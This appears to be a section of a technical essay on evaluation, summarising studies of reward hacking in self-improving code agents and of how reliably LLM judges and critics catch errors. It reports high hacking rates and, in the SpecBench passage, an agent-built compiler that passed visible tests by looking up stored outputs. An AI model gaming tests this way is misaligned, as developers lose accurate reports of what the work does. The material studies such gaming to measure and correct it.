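### The score an agent optimises and one it never sees

Testing what happens when a generator keeps revising to raise its score requires a second score that doesn't influence the revisions, because judging fixed outputs twice doesn't show the effect of revision. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used such a second score in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, where they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran every combination of model, setting and task three times. In each run, the model edited a program for 100 steps, guided by a public score.

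Forty-three tasks involved code for graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the isolated piece of code, and the hidden score was the training speed of a full model that used it. Ten other tasks involved problems such as scheduling and packing. For these, the public score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the hidden score didn't.

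By that definition, hacking occurred in 73.8% of the graphics runs and 46.8% of the others, across all settings. In the ordinary loop, the rates on graphics code and on the other tasks were 81.0% and 43.3% for Gemini, 70.5% and 55.7% for GPT, and 84.0% and 33.3% for Claude. The difference between the success rates on the public and hidden scores grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these two figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as a difference between success rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 73.8%.

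The label "hacking" may be too strong for some of these cases. Doubling the speed of code that takes up 2% of training time speeds up training by only about 1%, which measurement noise could hide. The run would then count as hacking even though the improvement was real.

The public scores came from running code, so this isn't a test of a language model's verdicts. But the researchers also tried a critic with almost complete shared context. At some steps, the model reviewed the search history, code changes and scores for signs of hacking, and its conclusions went into later prompts:

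| When the model reviewed its history | Hacking, graphics code | Hacking, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but there is no obvious reason why it would when reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, so chance may account for part of that result. The test also didn't include a critic with a fresh context, so we can't tell from the table whether sharing the history helped or hurt.

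*SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark by the same group, had agents build whole programs. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features. One agent's C compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. The search had earlier found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because the lookup version scored higher on the visible tests.

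A gap between the two scores doesn't always come from optimisation. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written without using this benchmark, scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the visible tests didn't cover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore suggests subtracting the gap at the start of optimisation from the gap at the end, and reporting both scores. The same calculation works for a feedback loop, with the evaluator's marks in place of the visible-test score.

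A longer search does not always mean more hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adapted the graphics test and found that hacking declined over successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own software.

### Without an answer key

A benchmark's official scoring can mislabel answers. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had GPT-5.1 answer 1,534 questions about databases. The benchmark's rule marked 54.2% of the answers right, but it rejected answers that gave 0.83 instead of 83%, and some of its reference queries were wrong. They used GPT-5.4 to relabel the answers. On a second benchmark, two people checked ten of the new labels and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

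If an outside judge decides which outputs are wrong, the paired test leaves out any errors the judge shares with the generator, which are the ones a critic with shared context is most likely to miss. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 to 21% on average. But these judges may still not err independently, because two judges that each err on 20% of items would share only about 11% of their combined errors by chance.

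Planting errors lets testers know for certain which items are wrong, but the result depends largely on which errors they plant. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one model found up to 71% of planted statistical errors but none of the reversed trends. *MedPhysBench* (2026) found that five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, detected at least 96.7% of planted errors in medical physics, with false alarm rates of at most 4%. Most of those errors were large, and half of the items contained one. If only 1% of real calculations were wrong, a model with exactly those rates would raise about four false alarms for every real error it caught. As in Song's experiment, planted errors also can't reveal misunderstandings that the model and its critic share.

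Human labels avoid that problem if the labellers know the subject and don't see the evaluator's verdict. But people also miss some kinds of error more than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both human readers and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication.

A modest sample can also correct the evaluator's average. Solving the earlier pass-rate formula for accuracy, with T and F again the shares of right and wrong outputs accepted, gives

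true accuracy = (pass rate − F) / (T − F)

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) used a small set of human labels to correct for judges that recognised over 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. This reduced the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%. The developer has to measure T and F separately for each context. In the worked example, T − F is 0.50 in the fresh context, so a two-point error in the pass rate shifts the estimated accuracy by four points. In the shared context, T − F is only 0.20, so the same error shifts the estimate by ten points.

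The paired test requires human labels only for outputs that received different verdicts in the two contexts. Suppose the evaluator rejected 45 of the example's 200 right outputs only in the shared context and 15 only in the fresh one. Adding the 50 wrong outputs with differing verdicts gives 110 outputs to label instead of 400. The labellers shouldn't know which context produced which verdict. Their labels are enough to calculate McNemar's statistic for right and wrong outputs, but estimating the false-positive rate also requires labels for a random sample of the outputs that received the same verdict in both contexts.
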